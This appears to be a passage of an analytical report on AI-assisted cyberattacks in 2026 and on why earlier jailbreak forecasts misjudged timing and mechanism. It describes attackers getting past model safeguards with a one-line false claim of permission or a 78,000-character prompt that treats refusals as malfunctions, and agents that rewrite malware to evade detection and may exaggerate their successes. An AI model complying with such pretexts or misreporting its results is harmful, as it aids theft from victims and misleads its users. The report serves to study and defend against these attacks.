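Google is in a better position to recognise the use of AI in attacks because its Mandiant division investigates break-ins for victims and the company can see how people misuse Gemini. CyberInsider reported that Google's September findings drew on both sources.

Google's warnings grew steadily stronger over the year. In February, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), part of a regular series from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), described "productivity gains" for hackers who used AI for research, phishing and malware. In May, GTIG wrote of an "industrial-scale application" of AI models. It subtitled its September edition "From Prompting to Autonomy". In November, GTIG said that agents' part in attacks had crossed "a significant threshold", as attackers moved to frameworks in which several agents work together.

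SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes a case from September in which a criminal group called TeamPCP used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and keys in less than six hours. The article doesn't mention a jailbreak.

Google also found that criminals were paying more than twice as much for stolen AI accounts as they had at the start of the year, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. The higher price could mean there were more buyers or fewer accounts for sale.

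The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). It said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones.

The FBI's public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), came on 5 December. It dates the campaigns to "at least October" and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. (An executive order requires the bureau to call AI "super intelligence".) Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that the FBI named no victims or culprits. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated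 AI tools, which could mean a dozen or several hundred.

The FBI published about 100 internet addresses linked to the attackers. Critics had faulted Anthropic's espionage report a year earlier for lacking this kind of evidence. The FBI also listed signs of an AI agent at work: it makes decisions faster than a person, quickly alters failed requests, and uses passwords it has just discovered. Speed alone is weak evidence, since ordinary attack scripts are fast too. A program that works out why a request failed and sends a better one is harder to explain without AI.

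Japan did not establish that AI was involved in the breaches it counted. Google and the FBI did identify attacks that used AI, but published no count. Miessler's database lists 177 AI-assisted attacks for 2026, up from 80 for 2025, but it depends on announcements like these. The announcements aren't fully independent, because Google and the FBI both describe attacks with the same tool. AI-assisted attacks very likely rose sharply in 2026, but nobody can say whether they doubled or rose tenfold.

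### The hardest part becomes a free download

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers were abusing ARTEX, a program for authorised security testing, within weeks of its release in July 2026.

An agentic framework like this runs scanners and other hacking tools, gives the model the results, and carries out the model's next instruction. In 2025 Jacob Klein of Anthropic called building such a system the hardest part of the Chinese espionage campaign. By the following summer anyone could download one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes "highly-automated intrusions" that used these frameworks, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one turned software flaws into working attacks by itself.

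ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, on 8 October, too late to stop it spreading. A search of internet scans from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 (90%) of which first appeared after that date. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers.

The timing fits the rise in Britain from September and in Japan from October. This suggests a link, but Japan's figures would look the same if another tool or a newly discovered flaw in popular software had caused the rise.

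### "I'm allowed to do this"

The best evidence of how many of these attackers had to defeat a safeguard comes from their own chat histories. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave a log of the user's prompts on the user's computer. For *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini and colleagues (2026) at Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, collected a large number of these logs from machines that attackers had used.

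Researchers found no sophisticated tricks. The attacker usually wrote something as simple as "I'm allowed to do this", and the model went ahead, whichever company had made it. The spies of 2025 had used a more elaborate pretext, inventing an employer.

Refusals rarely did much to stop attacks. When a model refused to help one attacker, he or she switched to an uncensored version, which complied. In another case, a model objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, but it had already helped build the tools.

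A one-line lie about having permission counts as a jailbreak if the model would have refused without it. The model might have complied anyway with many requests, such as scanning a server. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same requests without the claim of permission and comparing how often they comply. Some users may have been telling the truth, since many of the logs came from people hunting for vulnerabilities, often for the rewards that companies pay for reports of them.

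Attackers tell the same lie to their victims. The FBI warns that attackers' programs may identify themselves to a website with words such as "authorized" or "security-scan".

Talos could study only attackers who carelessly left their logs exposed. More careful attackers may use better jailbreaks, or models that don't refuse requests. If anything, this bias makes the result more worrying, because the safeguards often failed against people who weren't very good at hiding.

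The same people weren't necessarily good at hacking either. Biasini and colleagues found that novices could produce malicious programs that worked, but the programs did little and the novices didn't know how to improve them. Experts got the models to write sophisticated tools. Both groups lied to get past the safeguards, but what they achieved afterwards depended largely on what they already knew.

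### 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found a much weaker link between skill and danger. They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched it to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware or other offensive tools. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Most attackers were therefore still using AI to prepare attacks, at least until March 2026, even though 80% of them had access to an agent through Claude Code.

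The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

A user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of Anthropic's score, so differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the differences in the other components. This is compatible with Talos's findings because Talos looked at how well the finished tools worked, while Anthropic scored how worrying the activity was. An unskilled programmer who tries to rob a hospital can therefore still score high.

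The score also adds its components, so an account can get a high total without a known victim. That makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate first. But a case counts as jailbreak-enabled harm only if it meets all four conditions, so the rise from 33% to 56% doesn't show that harm rose.

The 832 accounts are also not typical of attackers in general. Guru and colleagues chose them because there was enough detail to classify their techniques, which probably excluded many people whom Anthropic stopped early. Anyone who used only open-weight models would not have appeared. The study is good evidence of what people do with Claude once they get it to help them, but it does not estimate how many attackers needed a jailbreak.

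### Spies whose agents rewrote the malware

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a hacking group whose targets and methods fit Russian state espionage. Anthropic connects the hackers to a known group called Midnight Blizzard. They were mainly interested in Ukraine and military drones.

They copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone parts and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They got into email records at eight or more other organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel wi-fi to send malware to guests with links to Ukraine.

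CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit more than 20" government and defence organisations. As with the Chinese campaign in 2025, this figure is the number of targets, some of which appeared only in the group's plans or scouting.

The group used AI at every stage, most unusually to keep its malware from being detected. Agents monitored whether security products had started to detect the malware. When one did, the agents changed, rebuilt and retested the program until the product no longer detected it. The human operators intervened mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

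Faster rewriting of malware could matter a lot for defenders. Suppose a piece of malware works for 30 days before security companies learn to detect it, and a programmer needs 14 days to rewrite it. The spies then have a working tool for 30 of every 44 days, or 68% of the time. If agents can rewrite it in one day, that rises to 97%. Security companies would have to detect each new version much faster to protect their customers for as much of the time as before.

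Anthropic explains in detail what Claude did for the group, but not how the group got Claude to do it. Claude is supposed to refuse to make malware harder to detect, so the spies probably got around its safeguards. A prompt as simple as the sentence in the Talos logs may have been enough.

### A login token every minute

The same report describes less selective attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it.

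One French-speaking affiliate built a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. These keys let him into many of his victims' systems. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the intruders then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let a program into an account without a password, from over 40 companies. According to Anthropic, "AI agents performed nearly all of the work."

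The criminals took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. They also gained access to systems that held the records of tens of millions of an airline's passengers.

They also stole some of their victims' AI keys. They used one to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, for about three weeks at the key owner's expense.

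One of the attackers claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies that he had also robbed. If that is true, he acted as both an authorised tester and a thief against the same companies, and presumably made similar requests to Claude in both roles. Anthropic now asks security professionals to apply for access to some of the riskier capabilities. This is more promising than asking Claude to guess a user's intentions, although this man's record of legitimate rewards might have helped his application.

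ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had agents, so the affiliates could surely have carried out some of these thefts without Claude. It is much less likely that they could have searched 1.8 million apps or understood so many unfamiliar systems so quickly without it.

All the hacking cases in the report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. The safeguards may have worked, or the attackers may not have needed more capable models. The second explanation is quite plausible, given how much attackers did with the weaker ones.

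### A 78,000-character jailbreak

The clearest jailbreak of the year occurred in an attack on a European telecommunications company. In November 2026, the security company Malbear Labs was searching the internet for unprotected folders and found one that a hacker had been using. It contained reports by the hacker's AI agent and more than 70 transcripts of the agent's sessions. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes what these files showed.

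The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash. The hacker had given it a prompt of about 78,000 characters, equivalent to roughly 13,000 English words, with instructions that included treating any refusal as a malfunction. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts.

For more than two weeks the agent attacked the telecom company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. The hacker chose which part of the network to attack and put three machines off limits, but many of his messages were as short as "Go on" or "Stop". When security software blocked one method of attack, the agent tried something else without being told to. When the software blocked a tool for passing traffic through the network, the agent wrote a new one.

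In this case the agent itself broke in and extracted dozens of sets of passwords and other credentials, whereas the hacker with a DeepSeek agent in Unit 42's earlier case carried out the confirmed damaging attacks by hand.

The agent reported getting much more, including access to millions of patient records in a database that still had its default password. DeepSeek may have exaggerated its successes, as Claude did to the Chinese spies in 2025. Malbear doesn't say in its post whether it checked the agent's claims with any of the victims, or whether all 13 organisations were breached.

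It is also unclear how much the 78,000-character prompt helped. The absence of refusals might mean that the prompt worked perfectly, or that the model would rarely have refused without it. The hacker presumably wrote or copied such a long prompt because they thought it was useful, but judging by the Talos logs, one sentence might have been enough.

### How strong are the three cases?

| Condition | Russian spies | ShinyHunters affiliates | European telecom |
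|---|---|---|---|
| Real victim or loss | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the full extent is unconfirmed |
| Model had safeguards | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly, in the form of refusal training |
| Attacker defeated them | Probably | Probably | Very likely, with a long jailbreak prompt |
| Model's help made a difference | Likely, mainly in speed | Very likely | Very likely |

The telecom attack has the best evidence of a jailbreak, because outsiders found the prompt itself, while the cases from Anthropic have better evidence of loss. None of the three is conclusive, but all are stronger than the best candidates from 2023 and 2024, which were fake pictures of celebrities.

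The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, doesn't count as harm from jailbroken AI, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test and no one had jailbroken them.

These three cases can't show how much of the total rise depended on defeating safeguards. Judging by the Talos logs, many attackers did defeat them, but some would have switched models if they had failed. If every commercial model had refused every malicious request in 2026, the attacker who switched to an uncensored model would have lost perhaps a few minutes. The ShinyHunters affiliates would have been set back more, because a weaker open model might not have handled so many unfamiliar systems. Fewer attackers needed jailbreaks than used them, and the autumn's combination of free frameworks and cheap open models probably reduced the number who needed them.

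### Old attacks with less time to respond

Many security specialists think talk of a new era is overdone. The National Cyber Security Centre said the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a round-up of research from the summer, similarly concluded that phishing, stolen passwords, badly configured systems and tampered software were still the main dangers. SecurityWeek expected the basic contest between attackers and defenders to stay as it has been since the internet began.

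The cases support this. The agent in the telecom attack got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, then used two others from 2013 and 2020. The ShinyHunters affiliates relied on passwords that developers had left exposed. Even the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance began with a malicious advertisement and a fake job interview.

The sceptics are right about the methods, but attacks that take less effort leave companies less time to respond. Suppose a company takes ten days to install a security fix and faces a 1% chance each day that somebody attacks the flaw. Its risk over the ten days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If agents let attackers try five times as many companies, the daily chance becomes 5% and the ten-day risk rises to about 40%. To get back to 10%, the company has to install the fix in two days. The advice is the same as before, but most companies would find it very hard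 to follow that fast.

The number of known flaws may also grow. THE Journal reports that an AI system built by Unit 42 examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities, nearly all of them previously unreported. Unit 42 searched for flaws so that people could fix them, but attackers can run the same kind of search, and each new fix adds to the number that companies have to install in time.

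In an earlier assessment, the NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027, and so increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. That forecast, which did not depend on jailbreaks, fits the events of 2026 well.

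## Why the predictions were wrong about timing and mechanism

Unlike the NCSC's forecast, most of the 2023 warnings focused on jailbreaks and suggested that harm would come soon. This table compares the main forecast in each of seven cases with the record up to December 2026.

| Case | Prediction | Deadline | What happened | Safeguards defeated? | Did that matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackBerry's survey | A successful cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT" | January 2024 or January 2025 | A ransomware gang in Hangzhou confessed to using ChatGPT in late 2023 | No sign of it | No |
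| Criminal chatbots | Tools like WormGPT would make fraud much more effective | None | WormGPT had about 200 customers and no known victims, while a trade in stolen access grew | Yes by Storm-2139, but WormGPT had none at first | Perhaps, for Storm-2139 |
| Prompt injection | A security and privacy "disaster" | None at first, later the end of 2026 | Many flaws, few known attacks, no known large theft | Mostly beside the point | No |
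| Harmful information | A flood of false and dangerous content | None | Propaganda found small audiences, but sexual images spread widely | By some propagandists and the 4chan contestants, rarely by Grok's users | A little |
| Biological weapons | "A substantial risk" that AI could fill in every missing step | July 2025 to July 2026 | AI supplied much of the knowledge, with no known attack | By some scientists | No known harm |
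| Agents | More risk from jailbreaks once AI systems act on their own | None | Extortion and espionage campaigns in 2025 | Yes, with a false story | Very likely |
| Attacks in 2026 | More attacks on known flaws | 2027 | A sharp rise in the autumn | Often, usually with a short lie | For some attackers |

The last two forecasts, from Zou and colleagues and from the NCSC, were the most accurate. Both forecasts depended on what AI would be able to do for an attacker, and neither group treated a new jailbreak as a sign that harm was near.

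An explanation of the other errors has to account for both the quiet of 2023 and 2024 and the change afterwards. None of the several proposed explanations fits every row of the table.

### Jailbreaks were easy to come by

A shortage of jailbreaks didn't cause the quiet, though the largest count of them is weaker evidence for this than it looks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) sorted 2,224,629 real chatbot conversations and counted 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 failed ones, together about one conversation in 20.

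These labels depend only on how toxic the text was, not on what the user was trying to do. Software scored the user's side and the chatbot's side of each conversation for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers called the conversation a successful jailbreak if both sides scored above 0.5, and a failed one if only the user's side did. If someone swears at a chatbot over a wrong answer and gets a polite apology, the conversation is therefore labelled a failed jailbreak. A conversation in which a thief politely asks for a payroll email and gets it is labelled normal.

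Somebody planning a crime had good reason to avoid all the sources of these conversations. More than nine in ten came from public collections of ordinary people's chats. The rest came from a site where people shared their wildest exchanges with ChatGPT and from two DEF CON hacking conventions, including the 2023 one, where the White House backed a mass test.

The working jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected are better evidence. Anyone who wanted a jailbreak in 2023 could get one. Creo and colleagues found that the toxic conversations were hardly more complex than the normal ones, on measures such as length and variety of words. That fits the Talos logs, where a one-line claim of permission was usually enough.

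### Safeguards improved after the quiet years

The safeguards may have kept attackers out anyway, and some of them certainly got better. At the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Xander Davies leads a team that attacks models so that companies can fix the weaknesses. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) measured progress by how long his testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests.

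| Difference between the two targets | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Same model, different topic | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours, for biological misuse |
| Different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies's team still managed to jailbreak every model it had tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the testers used a jailbreak that was already public on the model that took 10 minutes, but had to invent a new one for the model that took 7 hours. Davies attributes the difference to the companies' investment in filters and training. More capable models were only slightly harder to break, so companies can't expect the problem to disappear as models get smarter.

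These gains came too late and covered too little to explain why the predicted wave didn't arrive. The two models in the first row date from 2024 and 2025, and AISI tested them on biological misuse. On most other subjects, ten minutes was still enough to get past the safeguards. Creo and colleagues found some earlier progress, with chatbots' replies becoming less toxic in June 2023 while users stayed as toxic as before, but politer replies wouldn't have stopped a fraudster. If safeguards had been holding back a wave in 2023, it should have come when they were weakest. Instead, documented harm rose as safeguards got stronger, although it might have risen further without them.

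This explanation fits biological weapons best, because AI companies have their strongest safeguards there and no attack is known to have happened. The evidence is still weak, since such attacks would be rare anyway. The explanation fits the 2025 extortion campaign least, because Anthropic banned the accounts only after the thefts.

By 2026 the best safeguards covered hacking too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. But an attacker can choose another company's model. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable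 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and puts the likely cost of breaking them above $14,000. The attacks broke Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 and Grok 4.5 for $58, or $24 for hacking alone.

These prices assume an attacker with little skill who has FAR.AI's own tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. Even if xAI had brought Grok up to the level of the best two, an attacker could still have broken one of the four models for under $300.

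*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests that attackers may also be saving their best jailbreaks for stronger models, but its argument is based on a toy model rather than any observed case.

### Early models had little dangerous help to give

A jailbreak can't make a model do more than it is capable of. AISI estimates that in early 2023 the best models succeeded about half the time on hacking tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025 they succeeded as often on tasks that take an expert over an hour. On tasks for someone with less than a year's experience, their success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. A model also completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025.

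Steady progress of this kind can look sudden to an attacker. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and any mistake ends it. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, the share of break-ins it finishes rises from about 1% (0.8²⁰) to 36%. Real agents can retry, so the jump is less sharp in practice, but it helps explain why people who watched chatbots write buggy malware in 2023 were surprised by the campaigns of 2025.

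Access limited the harm from prompt injection as much as ability did, because a stranger can steal something valuable through a bot only if the bot is connected to it. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD turned off its customer-service bot because customers had found they could make it swear. Willison quotes The Economist's account of the episode, which called the abuse "annoying".

Jailbreaking could also make a model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this. One of the researchers was Florian Tramèr, who had predicted the "disaster" of 2023. They needed questions that had known answers but that a model would refuse, so they took mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions and instructed or further trained models to refuse them. For a model that already had safety training, they reworded the mathematics problems to be about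 bombs or drug trafficking. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak.

The jailbreak tax is (*B* − *J*)/*B*, where *B* is the share of questions the original model gets right and *J* is the share the jailbroken model gets right when it doesn't refuse. One Llama model solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems before the researchers made it refuse them. The most damaging jailbreak left it solving roughly 8%, a tax of about 91%. The answers still looked coherent. In one, a jailbroken model worked fluently through a question about a smuggler's pay but arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

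Other jailbreaks barely reduced the model's ability, and how often a jailbreak worked was a poor guide to how much ability was lost. An attacker who tried several could therefore have kept most of the model's ability, so the loss can't have protected anyone from a patient attacker. It does show that researchers who counted every answer as a success were overstating the danger.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in answers to harmful requests. The researchers used a language model with web search to check each step of 245 sets of instructions that four public collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The model rejected 58 of them (24%), mostly for factual errors or steps that didn't fit together. The rejected share ranged from none in one collection to 51% in another, though the samples were small.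 The checking model was not especially strict, since it accepted 42% of a separate set of deliberately wrong answers written by models.

The loss of accuracy from jailbreaking has since shrunk. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum effort, and only 2% under the strongest jailbreak, which also got past Anthropic's filters at least 92% of the time. Nikolić and colleagues had not found that larger models lost less accuracy, but they compared three sizes of one Llama generation, while Zhu and colleagues included newer models and let the best one reason for longer.

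Jailbreaks may still reduce a model's performance more when it works as an agent. In a preliminary test on one agent task, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Small losses add up over many steps, which gives attackers a reason to prefer a short lie to an elaborate prompt.

The weakness of the models explains well why state-linked groups gained little from ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. It doesn't explain the fake pictures of Taylor Swift, because image generators could already do all the damage that the 4chan contestants wanted. It doesn't explain phishing either. In 2023 researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalised phishing messages for more than 600 British members of parliament, according to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025). *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) describes an experiment with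 101 people in which 54% clicked on links in emails that an AI had researched and written by itself. Emails by human experts also got 54%, and generic scam emails got 12%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's true rate could be 20 percentage points higher or lower, but its emails clearly did better than the generic ones. BlackBerry's respondents worried most about phishing, and they were right that chatbots could do it.

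### Attackers had easier routes

A fraudster could get persuasive emails from a chatbot without a jailbreak. Blue41, a security company, argued that criminals would rather remove the refusals from an open-weight model once than keep looking for prompts that get round a provider's changing defences. It also thought that jailbroken answers added little to what search engines and textbooks offered, though it expected that to change.

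WormGPT's developer didn't need a jailbreak because they picked a model that nobody had trained to refuse. The Binance hackers also had no obvious need for prompt injection.

The Chinese spies of 2025 are harder to explain this way. They could have run an open-weight model, which Anthropic could not have monitored. They deceived Claude instead, presumably because they valued an agent's work more than secrecy. AISI cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best commercial ones in late 2025. That gap can matter a great deal in a long break-in, where every step has to work, though it hardly matters for a phishing email.

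### Most criminals took their time

Forum posts suggest that fraudsters discussed AI long before they made much use of it. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the underground forum Dread, divided posts about fraud into six stages. The early stages, where people talk about tools and techniques, already included AI vocabulary before ChatGPT. In the two late stages, execution and extraction, AI first appeared 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release, in about May 2024 and February 2025. Even then it was rare, with eight mentions in more than 1,000 events. Some fraudsters may have used AI without posting about it.

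*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which draws on several large datasets from the cybercrime underground, describes criminals' early use of AI as "prosaic". They used it mainly for schemes that earn small sums at large scale, such as simple click fraud. Coding with AI became widespread among them only in 2026, and it worked well only for those who were already skilled.

Slow adoption fits the market for criminal chatbots, where many forum users doubted that the products were any good. But the Hangzhou gang was using ChatGPT within a year of its release, and attackers were abusing ARTEX within weeks. Criminals can probably adopt new tools quickly, but in 2023 they had working methods and little reason to change them. They moved faster when the tools became worth having. If so, the weakness of the early models caused much of the delay.

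### Some harm went unrecorded

Incident databases miss most small frauds, so they may make the harm look smaller than it was. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam text messages that people had posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to start a conversation, such as romance scams and messages supposedly sent to a wrong number. Chatbots, which are good at conversation, became widely available in the same period.

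The researchers couldn't tell which messages a model had written, so they don't claim that AI caused the rise. Scam operations also employ many people to write messages. If chatbots did contribute, the wave predicted in 2023 did partly arrive, though nobody could have proved it, and it consisted of AI-assisted fraud committed mostly without jailbreaks.

Larger harms are less likely to stay hidden, and a large biological attack would have been noticed. Under-reporting also can't easily explain the later rise, when agents began carrying out break-ins by themselves.

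### Some forecasters had something to sell

BlackBerry and SlashNext both sold protection against the dangers they warned about. Dubious numbers also spread beyond the companies that produce them. *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026), an academic survey, repeats a claim by Cybersecurity Ventures, a publisher of market forecasts, that 2% of malware in 2021 and 50% in 2025 was made with the help of language models. That would mean 1.7 million cases in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and 55 million in 2024. Yet in 2024, HP's researcher thought evidence of a single such campaign was worth announcing.

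Researchers had their own reasons to focus on jailbreaks. An automatic attack with a success rate makes a neat paper and a good headline, though a criminal may have no use for it. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, complains that attacks found by optimisation, like those of Zou and colleagues, had taken over too much of the literature. It says that few researchers had asked whether these attacks mattered for real safety, and that most had ignored people who jailbreak a model by conversing with it over several messages.

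But a commercial motive doesn't make a forecast wrong. Anthropic had as much to gain as BlackBerry, but later evidence has mostly supported its warning about agents. Willison had no security product to sell, and he has been waiting since 2023 for a prompt injection attack that causes large financial losses. The pursuit of sales and headlines explains why the public heard so many confident warnings, but not why attackers did so little.

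### What changed by 2026

Little harm from jailbroken AI was recorded in 2023 and 2024, probably mostly because the models were weak and attackers had easier methods. These two causes reinforced each other, since a fraudster had little reason to jailbreak a chatbot to save ten minutes if an old template or an ordinary request did the same job. Slow adoption probably added some delay, but the state-linked groups that did start early gained little from it. Safeguards explain only a small part of the lack of recorded harm, because so many attackers never needed to defeat them. Unrecorded fraud may also have been substantial.

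The models' weakness was disappearing by 2025 and no longer explains much in hacking. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and the next models beat that pace too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the start of December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. In biology, by contrast, practical help for novices remains unproven.

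Attackers still take easier routes when they can, but those routes now often involve AI. In 2023 the easy option was usually to do without a chatbot. By the autumn of 2026 it was often a free framework used with a cheap open model or a stolen API key. The strongest safeguards also matter more than they did, because when a leading model refuses a request, attackers can't download an equivalent for some months. Earlier refusals, such as refusing to explain lockpicking, rarely withheld anything that attackers couldn't already get elsewhere.

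The forecasters were also wrong about the mechanism. They saw safeguards failing every week and assumed that safeguards were the main barrier between criminals and serious harm. But in 2023 the models could seldom do much that a criminal needed, even with the safeguards removed. By the time they could, many attackers were able to go around the safeguards.

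## How to make and read warnings about future capabilities

People can be right to warn about an attack and prepare for it even if it never happens, just as someone who buys fire insurance hasn't wasted the premium if the house never burns down. The preparations were justified if they were worth the money and effort, given how likely the attack seemed at the time.

### When a precaution pays

A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the harm is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of the precaution and *L* is the loss it would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers leave work for an hour at $10 each, they lose $60. If a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, they lose $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in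 ten of his warnings could then be false.

Suppose a clinic in 2023 could spend $40,000 a year on physical login keys, which make a stolen password useless to a thief. A break-in would cost the clinic $2 million, and the keys would stop half of break-ins, so *L* is $1 million. The keys are worth buying if the annual chance of a break-in is above 4%. If it is 10%, the clinic pays $40,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. Even then, the clinic would probably have had no break-in that year without the keys, so its accountant may well consider them a waste.

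BlackBerry's survey couldn't have helped the clinic decide, because the respondents were predicting an attack somewhere in the world and the clinic needed to know its own risk. If there is a 51% chance that one company among millions will be attacked, the risk to each of them barely rises.

The rule can justify expensive precautions against unlikely disasters. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, considers a scenario in which AI lets many more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. It estimates that the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, equivalent to an average of 12,000 extra deaths, or about $100 billion, a year. A precaution that removed a tenth of the extra risk would be worth up to $10 billion a year. Yet even at the higher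 risk, the chance of going 20 years without such an epidemic would be 82% (0.99²⁰).

People who fear ruin should accept more false alarms than people who care only about their average loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example in which a damaging frost comes on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the damage. Giving a false alarm on 8% of the days without frost minimizes the average loss, but 23% is the best rate for limiting the loss in an unusually bad month.

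### What false alarms cost

The villagers in the fable stopped coming, and Roulston and Smith included this in their calculation by assuming that people respond less often when warnings are less reliable. In their simplest version, if the boy warns whenever the chance of a wolf is above *t*, the villagers respond to a share *t* of his warnings. When responding takes very little effort and all probabilities from 0 to 100% come up equally often, his warnings prevent a share *t* × (1 − *t*²) of the losses. The first factor is how often people respond, and the second is the share of losses that a warning precedes. A boy who warns at 10% prevents only about 10% of the losses, because the villagers respond to only a tenth of his warnings. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents 38%. The UK's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

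This seemingly strong argument for keeping quiet about unlikely dangers is weaker for rare disasters. When Roulston and Smith modelled rare events and an audience with little patience for false alarms, raising the warning threshold cut costs by less than 5%. Such an audience acts only on near-certain forecasts, and hardly any forecasts of rare events are near-certain.

It is also unclear how much false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined casualties since 1986 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for factors such as tornado strength. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, in counties where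 on average about 87% of warnings were false. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they had taken shelter or other precautions. They also overestimated how accurate the warnings were.

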